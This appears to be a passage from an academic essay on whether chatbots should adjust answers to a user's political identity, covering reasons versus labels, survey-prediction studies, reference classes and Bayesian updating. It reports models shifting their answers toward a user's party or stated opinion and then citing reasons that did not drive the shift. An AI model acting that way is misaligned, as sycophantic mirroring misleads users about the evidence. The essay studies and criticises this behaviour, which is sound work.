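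Optimists and pessimists agree more on this point than their dispute suggests. The user's reason is transparent because it describes what would make the increase bad, namely that people like her would lose their jobs. A model that discusses this with her can respond to the consideration itself, which is what Enoch thinks we want from moral judgment. She can also come to understand the question better, which is what Hills wants.

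### Reasons that are borrowed, predictable or missing

People often form an opinion first and look for reasons afterwards. The user may have opposed the increase because her party did, and only later read about rents in Seattle. Strawson has an imagined defender of responsibility say that people's reasons "often really are their reasons", not rationalizations, but Strawson presents this as common knowledge and gives no evidence. Woodard argues that party shapes positions, which is a reason to expect rationalization fairly often on political questions.

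Her claim that rents in her county are half those in Seattle is true or false regardless of why she made it. A rationalization can be a good argument for her view even if it doesn't explain why she holds it. Its origin still matters, because someone defending a fixed position will tend to leave out the facts on the other side, so the model should supply them. The model also shouldn't assume that she will change her mind if it shows that her argument fails. Models may rationalize too. If a model moves its answer to the right because of a label and then cites small businesses in support, the reason it gives is not what changed the answer.

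Even if a user's party predicts their reasons as well as their opinions, a system that can predict an argument already has it and can judge it without knowing the party. For example, conservative Republicans may usually worry about small businesses. The user's party doesn't make that concern a better argument, and if it is a good one, it belongs in the answer to everyone who asks about the minimum wage, including Democrats. Predicted reasons also tend to be general, and party statistics would not have included the detail about the diner.

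A more difficult case is the user who is right but cannot say why. Knutzen points out that people learn moral norms long before they can justify them, and a child who believes that hitting is wrong is correct even if she can't explain why. The same is true of practical knowledge. Someone who has run a diner's kitchen for twenty years may be sure that the diner could not survive a large rise in wages, but have no figures to support this. It would be a mistake to dismiss her view because she can't argue for it.

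But her experience deserves weight, and she can state it easily even if she can't build an argument from it. The chatbot can treat her as a well-placed witness about the diner, while giving her opinion less authority on the effects of a national policy. If it knew only her party, it could not distinguish her from a Republican who has never worked in a restaurant.

If a chatbot's answers respond to arguments, they may unfairly favor people who write fluently over people who are less educated or writing in a second language. Some of the optimists about moral deference whom Knutzen cites defend it partly because it can empower people whom others have unjustly given too little credibility. A rule that counted only well-made arguments could again give such people too little credibility.

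The best protection is to judge what the user means rather than how well she puts it. A chatbot can do this well because it can restate a clumsy remark as a clear argument and ask whether that is what she meant. Knowing something about her may even help, if the model uses it to understand her words rather than to replace them. *Understanding that We're Getting Told* argues that listeners properly use a speaker's identity to interpret what she is telling them. For example, an Australian who says she votes Liberal supports a center-right party, and a model that knew where she was from would not mistake her for an American progressive.

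Articulate users will probably keep some advantage, because a person who raises a good objection gets an answer to it. Chatbots can reduce this advantage by including the strongest objections on each side in every answer, so that users don't have to think of them. Relying on demographic or political labels would not help, because it would give an inarticulate user her group's opinion, which is no use to her if she disagrees with it and can't explain why.

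### Asking what she thinks, and why

Moran argues that if speech were only a sign of what people believe, we should prefer a less fallible sign, ideally telepathy, because people can lie. Graham replies that for a great many beliefs there is no better sign than speech, and that "asking is easy". Moran's account gives another reason to ask, because the user would stand behind her answer. Moran and Graham disagree about what makes her word valuable, but on either account a party statistic is a poor substitute for it.

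As the earlier calculation showed, guessing is rarely better than asking when asking takes only a few seconds. Knutzen's condition that deference is called for only when a decision is urgent supports the same conclusion. Someone who must act at once may have to rely on whatever evidence is available, but a chatbot discussing the minimum wage rarely needs to guess the user's opinion before she can reply.

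Some users would find a question about their politics intrusive, and a chatbot that questioned everyone before answering would soon become tiresome. More seriously, Fu and colleagues found that stated opinions also shift most models' answers, so a chatbot that asked only "What do you think?" might end up adjusting its answer to the user's opinion instead of their identity.

For this reason, the chatbot should also ask the user why she holds her view. If she says "no, because wages here are half what they are in Seattle" instead of just "no," the chatbot has a claim to check and a better idea of what to explain, rather than only an opinion to agree or disagree with. It could first give the answer it would give anyone, with the main considerations on both sides, and then ask whether anything about her work or where she lives affects how she sees the issue. If she doesn't want to discuss her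 views, she can ignore the follow-up and still have a complete answer.

A statistic about her party is most defensible as a stopgap, when the system needs to know her opinion and can't learn it from her. If the system could have asked her but relied on the statistic instead, the statistic's accuracy is a weak excuse, because her answer would have been better evidence.

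## How well group membership predicts one person's opinions

A party label predicts people's answers fairly well on questions close to party loyalty itself. Over a broad range of questions, however, a person's party, ideology, age, gender and race together predict her answers surprisingly poorly. It is not generally safe to assume, as the earlier examples did, that 80 percent of conservative Republicans oppose a $15 minimum wage, or that a system can apply this figure to one of them.

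### Labels compared with a person's own answers

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An automated voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then took the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions, and took it again two weeks later. The model predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions from different kinds of information.

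| Basis of the prediction | Share of answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from group labels were only about one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Predictions from interview and survey answers together were 13.5 points more accurate than that guess. For comparison, people matched their own answers when asked again roughly 20 points more often than the guess did.

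Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, so that it could learn how each group tends to answer. It still reached only 62.2 percent with demographic information alone, compared with 75.2 percent with interviews and surveys, so the gap was not just due to missing information about group tendencies. The interviews had a slight advantage because people had happened to state the answer to about one question in ten, but survey answers alone did almost as well.

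A few relevant answers from a person can help predict their other opinions. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 a profile of each respondent, then added the respondent's five earlier answers most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose from 53.9 to 63.8 percent on Pew questions about gender and leadership, from 61.7 to 70.0 percent on trust in science, and from 45.7 to 52.1 percent on economic inequality. The profile already contained ten survey answers as well as demographics, so the study did not test labels alone, but the gains suggest that answers closely related to the question add information that a general profile lacks.

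Hwang and colleagues found much the same in 2023 with older models. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with the same demographics in the 2023 study had an agreement score of about .5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three past opinions on similar topics were as useful to a model as a profile with demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. So for the user who asks about the minimum wage, her view on one related question, such as rent control, might help a chatbot more than a long list of the groups she belongs to.

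Labels that leave out politics can predict even less. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used eleven facts about Lithuanian employees, including gender, age, education and position, to predict their answers to questions about work. A regression on these facts predicted the answers only 1.0 percent better than the answer frequencies of other employees did. All fourteen language models they tested on this task did worse than those frequencies. Attitudes to work may depend less on demographics than political opinions do, so the 1 percent figure may not hold for opinions on the minimum wage. But if race, gender, age and education usually predict little, the models that barely responded to them in Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiment were estimating users' opinions sensibly.

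### Where party is a good guide

Averages across 150 questions hide large differences between topics. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models correctly predicted more than 60 percent of individual answers about party competence, government performance and trust in institutions. Party identification largely determined those answers. Accuracy was between 40 and 60 percent on topics such as political participation and the economic outlook, and party identification only weakly constrained attitudes toward authoritarian leadership.

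These percentages should be judged against the number of possible answers, since 60 percent is a poor score on a yes-or-no question but a good one on a question with five options. It is unsurprising that a person's party predicts which party they consider competent. It is less obvious that it would predict their view of the minimum wage, because the parties disagree about it but a person's pay and job may matter too.

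Demographic labels are also weak evidence because they often bear on policy only through party. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) found that positions on issues predicted which party a person identifies with much better than identity traits did, and that adding the traits to the positions helped only slightly. Suppose that 60 percent of a religious group are Republicans and the rest Democrats, and that 80 percent of the Republicans and 20 percent of the Democrats oppose a $15 minimum wage. Only 56 percent of the group then oppose it, so a guess based on a user's religion would be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

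A system can also be accurate about a group but wrong about many of its members. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructs the vote shares of Czech parties from voters' demographic profiles. The method does not need to predict individuals accurately, as long as its errors are sufficiently uncorrelated across parties. Suppose that 60 of 100 users oppose the increase, and a system misclassifies 20 of them as supporters and 20 supporters as opponents. Its total is exactly right, but it is wrong about 40 people. So success at forecasting elections is no evidence that a chatbot can guess the opinion of the person it is talking to.

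### Exaggerated partisans

Models also tend to overestimate how much party and ideology explain. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was .26. In the model's answers from demographic profiles, it was .57. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a typical attitude shared about 7 percent of its variation with ideology among the participants and about a third in the model's answers. Real conservatives hold many more opinions that are unusual for conservatives than the simulated ones did. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered the model's correlation to .38, still above the participants' .26.

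The same thing happens when models describe the parties themselves. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) compared models' and people's answers to questions such as where the Democratic Party stands on a scale from 1 to 7. The models' answers partly reflected real differences between the parties but were more polarized than people's answers. The paper attributes this to the *representativeness heuristic*, which psychologists first described in people. Someone who relies on it judges a group by what distinguishes it from other groups, even if most members lack that feature. For example, if 30 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats wanted to abolish the minimum wage, abolition would be a distinctively Republican view that people could easily mistake for the typical one.

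In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models that imitated real users in American political debate overused partisan hashtags, emojis and emotionally charged phrases, and giving them more information could make the imitation less realistic. Park and colleagues found the opposite with interviews and surveys. The results may differ because the models in the first study wrote political replies, where a partisan style is easy to overdo, while those in the second answered survey questions.

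When a profile contains no political information, simulations typically make people's opinions too close to the average. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) simulated older people in France, Germany and Spain from seven facts about each person, such as age, income and marital status. The simulated answers to questions about attitudes to money and the future clustered around the population average. They varied more realistically when the simulations also included about 175 of the person's own survey answers. A chatbot could therefore overestimate how conservative a self-described conservative is, and also assume that a 70-year-old's opinions are closer to average than they are.

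Stereotypes do the most harm on questions that divide a party, and those are the questions on which its members most need to speak for themselves. Under the scoring rule from the case for using all the evidence, if 80 percent of conservative Republicans oppose the increase, a system that assumes all of them do has an average penalty of .20. That is worse than the .16 for an accurate credence but better than the .25 for ignoring the label. If only 60 percent of the group oppose a policy, an accurate credence has a penalty of .24, and a system that exaggerates to .9 has a penalty of .33, so it would have done better to ignore the label.

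### One user in several groups

Even an accurate frequency may be the wrong one to use. The user is a conservative Republican, but she also works in a diner. Suppose a survey about a $15 minimum wage gives these results, which are invented for illustration.

| Reference class | People surveyed | Oppose the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 1,000 | 80% |
| Restaurant workers | 500 | 30% |
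| Conservative Republicans who work in restaurants | 20 | 55% |

Her party suggests that she opposes the increase, and her job suggests that she supports it, a conflict known as the reference class problem. Both figures are correct, but they don't determine how people who belong to both groups answer. All 20 of the Republican restaurant workers could oppose the increase, or none of them, without changing either group's overall percentage.

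The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable data exist. Here that seems to be the class of 20, and the odds that she holds the predicted opinion are then close to even. But a sample of 20 is so small that the true figure could easily lie between about 33 and 77 percent. The larger classes give more precise estimates, but for people who resemble her less, and this rule gives no way to decide how much precision to give up for a closer resemblance.

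A statistician might combine the larger classes instead. If the whole population is evenly split, being a conservative Republican multiplies the odds of opposition by 4, and working in a restaurant multiplies them by 3/7. The combined odds are 12 to 7, a probability of about .63. This calculation draws on far more data than the class of 20 provides, but it assumes that, among people with the same opinion, conservative Republicans are as likely as anyone else to work in restaurants. That assumption could be wrong, and checking it requires data on people who belong to both groups.

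Narrowing the class as far as possible doesn't solve the problem either. Kotsoglou argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* (2022) that a class with a single member is no longer a reference class, because it has lost the generality that made it useful. If a system added the user's county, age and rent until she was the only member left, the frequency of opposition in that class would be either 0 or 100 percent, and the system would have to ask her opinion to know which.

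Kotsoglou objects to the whole practice of deciding individual cases from group statistics. In his example, a court requires a probability of 95 percent, and 96 percent of the women at a company suffer discrimination, so every woman there wins her case. If the figure were 94 percent, they would all lose, although the court would know nothing more about any particular woman. He concludes that a rule requiring specific evidence reflects a political choice to respect people's autonomy and dignity, not a statistical result.

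The numbers alone don't determine which reference class to use or what a court should do with it. But a group frequency that barely changes from one sensible class to another can still support a cautious estimate about one person, even if it can't justify a verdict.

### Doubts about the statistical model

Uncertainty of this kind may explain much of the unease about the courtroom cases. In *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, Steele and Colyvan (2023) argue that the main problem is basing a verdict on a single statistical model when we can reasonably doubt whether that model is sound and fits the case. They call this doubt *meta-uncertainty*, and they reject the search for a special property, such as sensitivity or a causal link, that statistical evidence lacks.

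Betty Smith's lawsuit shows how the probability depends on the choice of reference class. Rapid Transit had the only franchise on Main Street, but other companies' buses may have been more common at that hour or on that day, and the companies may have had different accident rates. Each possibility suggests a different reference class. The philosophers' Blue Bus case removes these doubts by stipulation. Readers have to accept the market share and decide the case without checking other evidence, such as a timetable. Steele and Colyvan suspect that many readers don't really do this, and that their reluctance to hold the company liable comes from doubts they were supposed to put aside.

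Wells's mock jurors are an obvious problem for this explanation, because they put the probability close to 80 percent and most still refused to find the company liable. Steele and Colyvan suggest that participants in such experiments may repeat the number in the story even if it doesn't match their own confidence. This is possible but needs testing, and they acknowledge that there has been little experimental work on the question.

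Doubts about a model can greatly change a probability. Steele and Colyvan discuss a real case in which DNA from a 1972 murder matched a man called John Puckett, and the chance that a random person would match was 1 in 1.1 million. If coincidence were the only possible cause of a false match, the match would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 million. But if a laboratory mix-up would also produce a false match once in 10,000 cases, the likelihood ratio would fall to a little under 10,000.

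The figure for conservative Republicans leaves out similar sources of error. Opinions may have changed since the survey, for example, or the user may not be typical of the people who took it. Suppose a system estimates a 70 percent chance that the 80 percent figure fits this user, and would otherwise consider her equally likely to support or oppose the increase. It should then put the chance that she opposes the increase at 71 percent (.7 × .8 + .3 × .5).

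Additional evidence helps only if it doesn't depend on the same doubtful assumption. Steele and Colyvan point out that a second laboratory can guard against a mistake by the first, but not against a contaminated sample that both test. Similarly, a second national poll of Republicans can show that the first was badly run, but not whether a particular Republican user resembles the people in either poll. The user's earlier remark about her own wages is a better check because it doesn't depend on that resemblance.

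On this account, statistical and individualized evidence differ only in degree. A verdict that depends on one eyewitness is also fragile, and Steele and Colyvan think we should have similar reservations about it. But people routinely ask whether a witness could see clearly and is telling the truth, while a precise percentage makes it easy to forget the assumptions behind it.

If the problem is doubt about the model, the problem should shrink when the statistic is well supported. One way to check that support is to repeat the calculation with several reference classes. If opposition to a $15 minimum wage stayed between 75 and 85 percent among conservative Republicans of every age, income, occupation and region, the choice of class would hardly matter, and a credence of about .8 would be reasonable. If opposition ranged from 30 to 80 percent, as it does across the classes in the invented survey,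 the system shouldn't assume that the user is more likely than not to oppose the increase. Steele and Colyvan admit that this check depends on which classes one includes, and no result would be stable with enough far-fetched classes.

Steele and Colyvan's account implies that a statistic that passed every check could be enough for a conviction. They accept something close to this in the prison yard case. They report no strong intuition against convicting all 100 prisoners if it is certain that 99 of them attacked the guard, and they think some of the unease about convicting just one comes from the unfairness of singling him out. Many readers will disagree, since convicting all 100 means knowingly convicting an innocent person. Steele and Colyvan also allow that statistical evidence may have other defects, so someone who accepts their diagnosis can still object that a reliable party statistic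 would be the same whatever a particular user thinks.

About 80 percent of conservative Republicans oppose the increase. Checking that figure can make it safer for a chatbot to use in a cautious guess about one of them. But guessing becomes better than asking only at 97 percent, and checking could not raise the figure that high, because one in five conservative Republicans would still support the increase.

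## Whether a predicted opinion says anything about the right answer

Even if a chatbot could tell from a user's party exactly what she thinks about the minimum wage, it would still need a reason to change its own answer. Her opinion is a reason only if her holding it makes it more likely to be true. For a factual claim, a short probability calculation can show whether it does.

### What the label adds

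Take the claim that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate at least a million jobs. The figures that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose a model has weighed the research and has a credence of .50 in this claim. A user then says she is a conservative Republican and asks about it. Assume that who asks doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, so that conservative Republicans make up 30 percent of the people asking in either case. Her political identity then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the credence stays at .50.

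The user probably believes the claim, and people's beliefs can be evidence. Suppose that the beliefs of conservative Republicans respond a little to the facts, so that 84 percent of them would believe the claim if it were true and 76 percent would if it were false. Because the model considers the claim equally likely to be true or false, its credence that the user believes it is .80, the average of the two.

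If she says she believes it, the likelihood ratio is 84 to 76, or about 1.1, and the model's credence rises to .525. If she says she doesn't, the ratio is 16 to 24 and the credence falls to .40. Before she answers, the model therefore has an 80 percent chance of ending at .525 and a 20 percent chance of ending at .40. The average is .50, where it started, because the likely small rise and the unlikely larger fall cancel out. The model therefore can't move in advance toward what she will probably say. The same is true with other figures, because when a model updates by likelihood ratios, the average of its possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, always equals its current credence.

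Even a stated opinion can provide no evidence if the model already knows what the group thinks. Suppose a reliable survey has found that 80 percent of conservative Republicans believe the claim about jobs. A randomly chosen member then has an 80 percent chance of believing it whether or not it is true, so her opinion adds nothing. The survey result itself might be evidence. A result of 84 percent would have favored the claim and 76 percent would have counted against it, but 80 percent is halfway between and favors neither. Any evidence the survey does provide about the claim is the same whether a Republican or a Democrat is asking.

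New information from the user can change the model's credence. Suppose she reports that restaurant employment fell sharply in a neighboring state after a similar increase, and the model didn't already have this information. If such a fall is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 2 to 1 and the credence rises from .50 to .67. If she instead repeats the stock argument that employers hire fewer people when labor costs more, and the credence already reflects that argument, it stays at .50.

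| What the model learns | Likelihood ratio | Credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The user is a conservative Republican | 1 | .50 |
| She also says she believes the claim | 84 to 76 | .525 |
| She also says she doesn't believe it | 16 to 24 | .40 |
| She says she believes it, and a survey has already fixed the group's rate at 80 percent | 1 | .50 |
| A new fact, twice as likely if the claim is true | 2 | .67 |
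| A stock argument the model has already weighed | 1 | .50 |

The .67 assumes the user has reported the fact correctly. Shapira and colleagues found that most of their models followed a wrong answer nearly as often when the user only said a lookup tool had returned it as when the tool returned it directly. They also argue that we should judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a model that shifted its answer because of a party label would have made a mistake even if the new answer was correct.

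### How a label can seem to be evidence

A model could still shift its credence through reasoning that looks sound. It might treat the user's predicted opinion as testimony from an independent witness, whose belief in the claim would raise its credence from .50 to .60 and whose disbelief would lower it to .40. The user has an 80 percent chance of believing the claim, so the model calculates (.8 × .60) + (.2 × .40) = .56. For a progressive Democrat with a 20 percent chance of believing the claim, the same method gives .44.

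The mistake is to combine numbers that describe two different people. Suppose a witness's belief in the claim would raise the model's credence from .50 to .60, and his disbelief would lower it to .40. He would believe the claim 60 percent of the time if it were true and 40 percent of the time if it were false, so there is a 50 percent chance that he believes it, and the two possible credences average .50. The user believes it 80 percent of the time because most of her group would believe it whether or not it were true. The two credences her answer could produce must also average .50, but with weights of 80 and 20 percent. If her disbelief would lower the credence to .40, her belief can raise it only to .525, and for her belief to raise it to .60, her disbelief would have to lower it to .10.

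The easier it is to predict that she believes a claim, the less her belief can support it. If our starting credence in the claim is .50 and there is an 80 percent chance that she believes it, learning that she does can raise our credence to at most .625, whatever we assume about her group. If every conservative Republican believed the claim whether or not it was true, we could predict her belief with certainty, but it would be no evidence for the claim.

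If the user demands a yes or a no, a six-point shift is enough to turn an undecided model's answer into a yes for a Republican and a no for a Democrat, but it could not reverse an answer the model was confident in. So even the mistake would poorly explain the behavior of the models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested, unless they were close to undecided on many questions.

### Opinions that nobody has stated

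A similar problem arises in philosophy for *conciliationism*, the view that you should become less confident when you learn that someone equally well placed to judge disagrees with you. Kelly asks in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* why the disagreement has to be actual. If a tyrant has killed everyone who would have disagreed with you, the survivors' agreement shouldn't reassure you. But somebody could disagree with almost anything you believe, and you can't suspend judgment about everything.

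Kelly argues that a merely possible disagreement should worry you only as much as the reasons someone could give for it. He uses Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers into two camps. He imagines a world with exactly the same arguments as ours in which, by accident, everyone who has studied the puzzle belongs to one camp. A student in that world who has carefully examined all the arguments would have no better reason to join that camp than a similar student in ours. On this view, predicting that a conservative would reject a model's answer is useful if it leads the model to look for good conservative arguments, but the prediction is no further evidence about the right answer once the model has weighed them.

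He makes a related point about opinions that people actually hold. Insurers charge teenagers more because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If an insurer could observe how recklessly one teenager drives, her age would no longer matter, and charging extra for it would count the same risk twice. Similarly, if you already have all the evidence on which someone bases her belief, treating the belief as further evidence may be double-counting.

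Kelly does not consider this decisive. People misjudge evidence, so a reasonable person's conclusion can be a sign of what the evidence supports. That applies to chatbots too, since a model may have misread the research on wages. But a conclusion is a sign only if someone reached it by judging the research, and a prediction that the user agrees with most of her party doesn't show that she has done so.

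Many philosophers reject Kelly's broader conclusion that you may keep your view when an equally competent person disagrees. But Barnett and Li, who defend the opposing view in *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, also give no support to shifts based on labels. They imagine a warehouse of a million coins, each with the same claim on one side and its denial on the other, and each more likely to land with the true side up. You can flip each coin only once, but flipping many would give you very good evidence about the claim. If a tyrant vaporized every coin that was about to land on the denial, you should still count those coins, because you know how they would have landed. An opinion can therefore be evidence even if nobody ever expresses it.

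In another version, your friend Nina searches the warehouse for coins that landed on the denial and returns with a list of a hundred. The list should not worry you, because she could have compiled it even if nearly all the coins had landed the other way. Barnett and Li conclude that a sample of opinions counts only if your selection method didn't favor one opinion. More exactly, the chance that a selected person holds the opinion should be about the same as the chance that any comparable person does. They call this a *selection constraint*.

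If the comparable people are Americans in general, a party label violates the constraint. Conservative Republicans believe the claim about jobs far more often than other people do, so choosing an opinion because a conservative Republican holds it is like taking coins from a shelf that somebody has already sorted. If the comparable people are other conservative Republicans, the user may be a fair sample, but the model has only predicted her opinion from the group's rate. That prediction differs from the tyrant's coins, which are evidence because somebody knew how each one would have landed.

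### Parties that agree on unrelated questions

The number of people who share an opinion matters less when they form their opinions together. Barnett and Li allow that partly independent opinions can still be useful, but opinions within a party may depend heavily on one another. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi lists nine disputed claims, including that the federal minimum wage should rise, that abortion is usually wrong, that the government should tighten gun control, and that the police unfairly target African Americans. Accepting one doesn't seem to commit anyone to accepting or rejecting another. Yet in a survey of 406 Americans, people who favored a higher minimum wage also tended to think the police unfair, with a correlation of .44. Political identification correlated with answers to the nine claims at .48 to .58. These correlations are much stronger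 than the average link with ideology among Park and colleagues' participants, but Joshi was discussing claims on which the parties are known to divide.

Joshi argues that this clustering is a problem for anyone who thinks their own party is reliably right. If one party is right about nearly all these claims, the other is wrong about nearly all of them, and ignorance alone wouldn't explain that. People who know no physics would get about half the answers right on a test with two options per question. If they got nearly all of them wrong, something would have to be leading them to the wrong answers. One basic error can do this for related questions, as when an engineer uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity and gets every calculation that depends on it wrong. Joshi doubts that any realistic error could do it across abortion, wages and policing. He finds it more plausible that neither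 party is right about nearly everything and that partisans often hold their views for reasons unrelated to whether they are true.

The most promising reply Joshi considers relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that conservatives respond more than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could argue that these concerns distort moral judgment, and a conservative could argue that liberals fail to recognize them. Either argument might explain why one side is repeatedly wrong, but would need a substantial moral defense. Joshi's argument is also weaker for obviously related questions, such as the minimum wage and business regulation, because a general view about the role of government bears on both.

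A chatbot that treated Republicans as reliable on these questions would have to move its answers toward them and away from Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel's models generally moved their answers toward both, which no single view about which party is reliable would justify.

A more modest view, that the opinions of both parties respond slightly to the facts, is consistent. Suppose that 24 percent of progressive Democrats would believe the claim about jobs if it were true and 16 percent if it were false. Given the earlier figures for conservative Republicans, members of each party would be right 54 percent of the time over many such claims, if half of the claims were true. A Democrat who says she believes the claim raises the model's credence from .50 to .60, whereas a Republican who says so raises it only to .525.

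So a model can properly use a person's party to decide how much weight to give their stated opinion, but it should give less weight to opinions typical of the group and more to dissent. Kimi-K2.5 may have done the opposite with Fu and colleagues' dissenting conservatives. Even .525 may be too high for the typical partisan. Joshi cites 2003 experiments by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen in which people's attitudes to a social policy depended "almost exclusively" on their party's stated position. If a user formed her opinion this way, it is mostly evidence of what her party says.

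### When it matters who is asking

The assumption that who asks doesn't depend on the truth fails for some labels. If raising the minimum wage eliminates jobs, more people will be able to say "I'm a waiter who was laid off after the increase." Suppose such people make up twice as large a share of askers if the claim is true as they do if it is false. The label then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises a credence of .50 to .67. This assumes that the model lacks good employment figures. If it had accurate ones, hearing from one more laid-off waiter would be as uninformative as the teenager's age.

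Learning that a user is conservative adds no evidence about whether conservatives are right. Even if this reasoning extends to parties, so that more people become conservative when conservatives are right, polls already show how many conservatives there are.

Belonging to a group can also give people evidence that others lack. Restaurant owners know their own accounts, for example, and people whom the police often stop know how the police behave during stops. Kelly accepts that you should often defer to someone who has seen evidence you haven't, because her belief then stands in for that evidence. Take the claim that a $15 minimum wage would close many restaurants in a county, and suppose that 90 percent of the county's restaurant owners would believe it if it were true and 40 percent would believe it if it were false. If the model's credence in the claim starts at .50, it rises to .69 when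 an owner says she believes the claim, or falls to .14 when she says she doesn't.

Even here, the label alone leaves the credence at .50, because the two possible results average out before she speaks. The model can learn from the label that her opinion is worth asking for. If the model predicted her opinion from a survey of owners that it had not yet taken into account, it could properly change its answer because of the survey. But it should then give the changed answer to everyone who asks about that county, including people who have never owned a restaurant.

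A label can also help determine the correct answer when a user asks about her own situation. Whether the increase would leave *her* better off depends partly on her job, her age and the county where she lives, so two users can receive opposite answers that are both correct.

Moral questions may seem to be another exception. Suppose the user asks whether a $15 minimum wage would be unjust. According to *speaker-relative subjectivism*, a person who calls something unjust is reporting that she disapproves of it, so her claim is true if she does disapprove. A system that was 80 percent sure the user disapproved of a $15 minimum wage should then be 80 percent sure that she would be speaking truly if she called it unjust. The inference from her opinion to the right answer would be trivial, and only the inference from her identity to her opinion would remain in doubt.

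This is an exception, but it gives the chatbot very little to tell her. If the chatbot called the increase unjust, it would be reporting its own attitudes, assuming it has any. It could report hers only by saying that she probably disapproves, which she knows better than it does. Subjectivism also implies that a Republican who calls the increase unjust and a Democrat who calls it just don't contradict each other, which many philosophers consider a good reason to reject the theory. The exception also doesn't cover the claim about a million jobs, because nobody's disapproval would make that claim true.

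*Expressivism* sounds similar but doesn't have the same consequence. Expressivists hold that someone who calls the increase unjust is expressing disapproval, as a sports fan does by booing, rather than reporting it. A report of disapproval is true if the speaker disapproves. But on early versions of the theory, such as the one A. J. Ayer defended in 1936, calling the increase unjust is no more true or false than a boo, so the user's attitude can't make it true.

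Later expressivists allow that moral claims can be true, partly because people can say things like "If the increase is unjust, Congress should reject it" without expressing disapproval of the increase. But on a common version of this view, calling a moral claim true means accepting it oneself, and noticing that someone else accepts it is not enough. An expressivist can consistently say that the increase would be unjust even if every American approved of it. Joshi likewise concludes that expressivism would not weaken his challenge to partisans.

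### How models weigh an opinion

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change their probabilities consistently when they learn someone's opinion. The researchers asked each model how likely an outcome was, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. These answers determine how likely the outcome should be given the evidence, so the researchers could check the model's stated probability for consistency even on questions with no agreed answer. They then asked for that probability again, adding that either a named third person or the user believed the outcome would occur. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a particular country would find it acceptable.

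When the models stated a probability directly, all six moved further toward the opinion if it was the user's than if it was the third person's. The extra shift was small for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.07 and 1.08 (assuming the paper uses natural logarithms). For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, it was equivalent to multiplying them by 3.2, enough to raise a probability of .50 to .76. The prompts gave no reason to think the user was better informed than the third person, so the extra shift is hard to defend as a response to evidence. But the models are all small or fairly old, and the experiment tested stated opinions, not group labels.

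Atwell and colleagues also report that the user's opinion made models less consistent when they had already overreacted to the evidence, and usually more consistent when they had underreacted. The first result follows from arithmetic, because a model that has overshot the right figure and moves further in the same direction must end up further from it. They describe the second as being right for the wrong reason. Their benchmark gives the user's opinion no weight, so even a justified move from .50 to .525 would count as an error. The comparison between the user and a third person is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how much an opinion is really worth.

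They then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. This reduced the additional effect of the user's opinion from a factor of 3.2 to about 1.1. But the third person's opinion, which had made no significant difference before, now nearly doubled the odds. The model treated the two sources more alike after training, but it still gave considerable weight to opinions that came without reasons.

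### What a user learns from a mirrored answer

A user may ask a chatbot about a minimum wage increase to check her own opinion. Suppose she has a credence of .60 that the increase would eliminate a million jobs, and she takes the chatbot for an independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time. Agreement from such an adviser has a likelihood ratio of 4, so if the chatbot agrees with her, her credence rises to .86. But if it would have agreed with her whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1 and her credence should have stayed at .60. If it mirrors her half the time and otherwise judges independently, the ratio is 1.5 and her credence should rise to only .69.

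A chatbot that answers according to a user's party instead of her stated opinion can mislead her even if she disagrees with her party. Suppose a Republican has a credence of .40 in the claim, and the chatbot tells her it is true. She takes this for an independent correction, and her credence rises to .73. She and the typical Republican have both moved toward the party's usual view without learning anything about jobs. If her Republican friends ask the same chatbot and get the same answer, she will think several sources have confirmed the claim, though all the answers come from the same assumption about Republicans.

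*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a more general result about a user who reasons perfectly but believes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample of the world. The chatbot actually generates the examples she would expect to see if the hypothesis she just stated were true. Averaged over all the hypotheses she might have stated, the examples appear exactly as often as her existing beliefs led her to expect, so on average they leave those beliefs unchanged. A large population of such users would get no closer to the truth, even though an individual who keeps seeing examples that fit her hypothesis becomes more and more certain of it.

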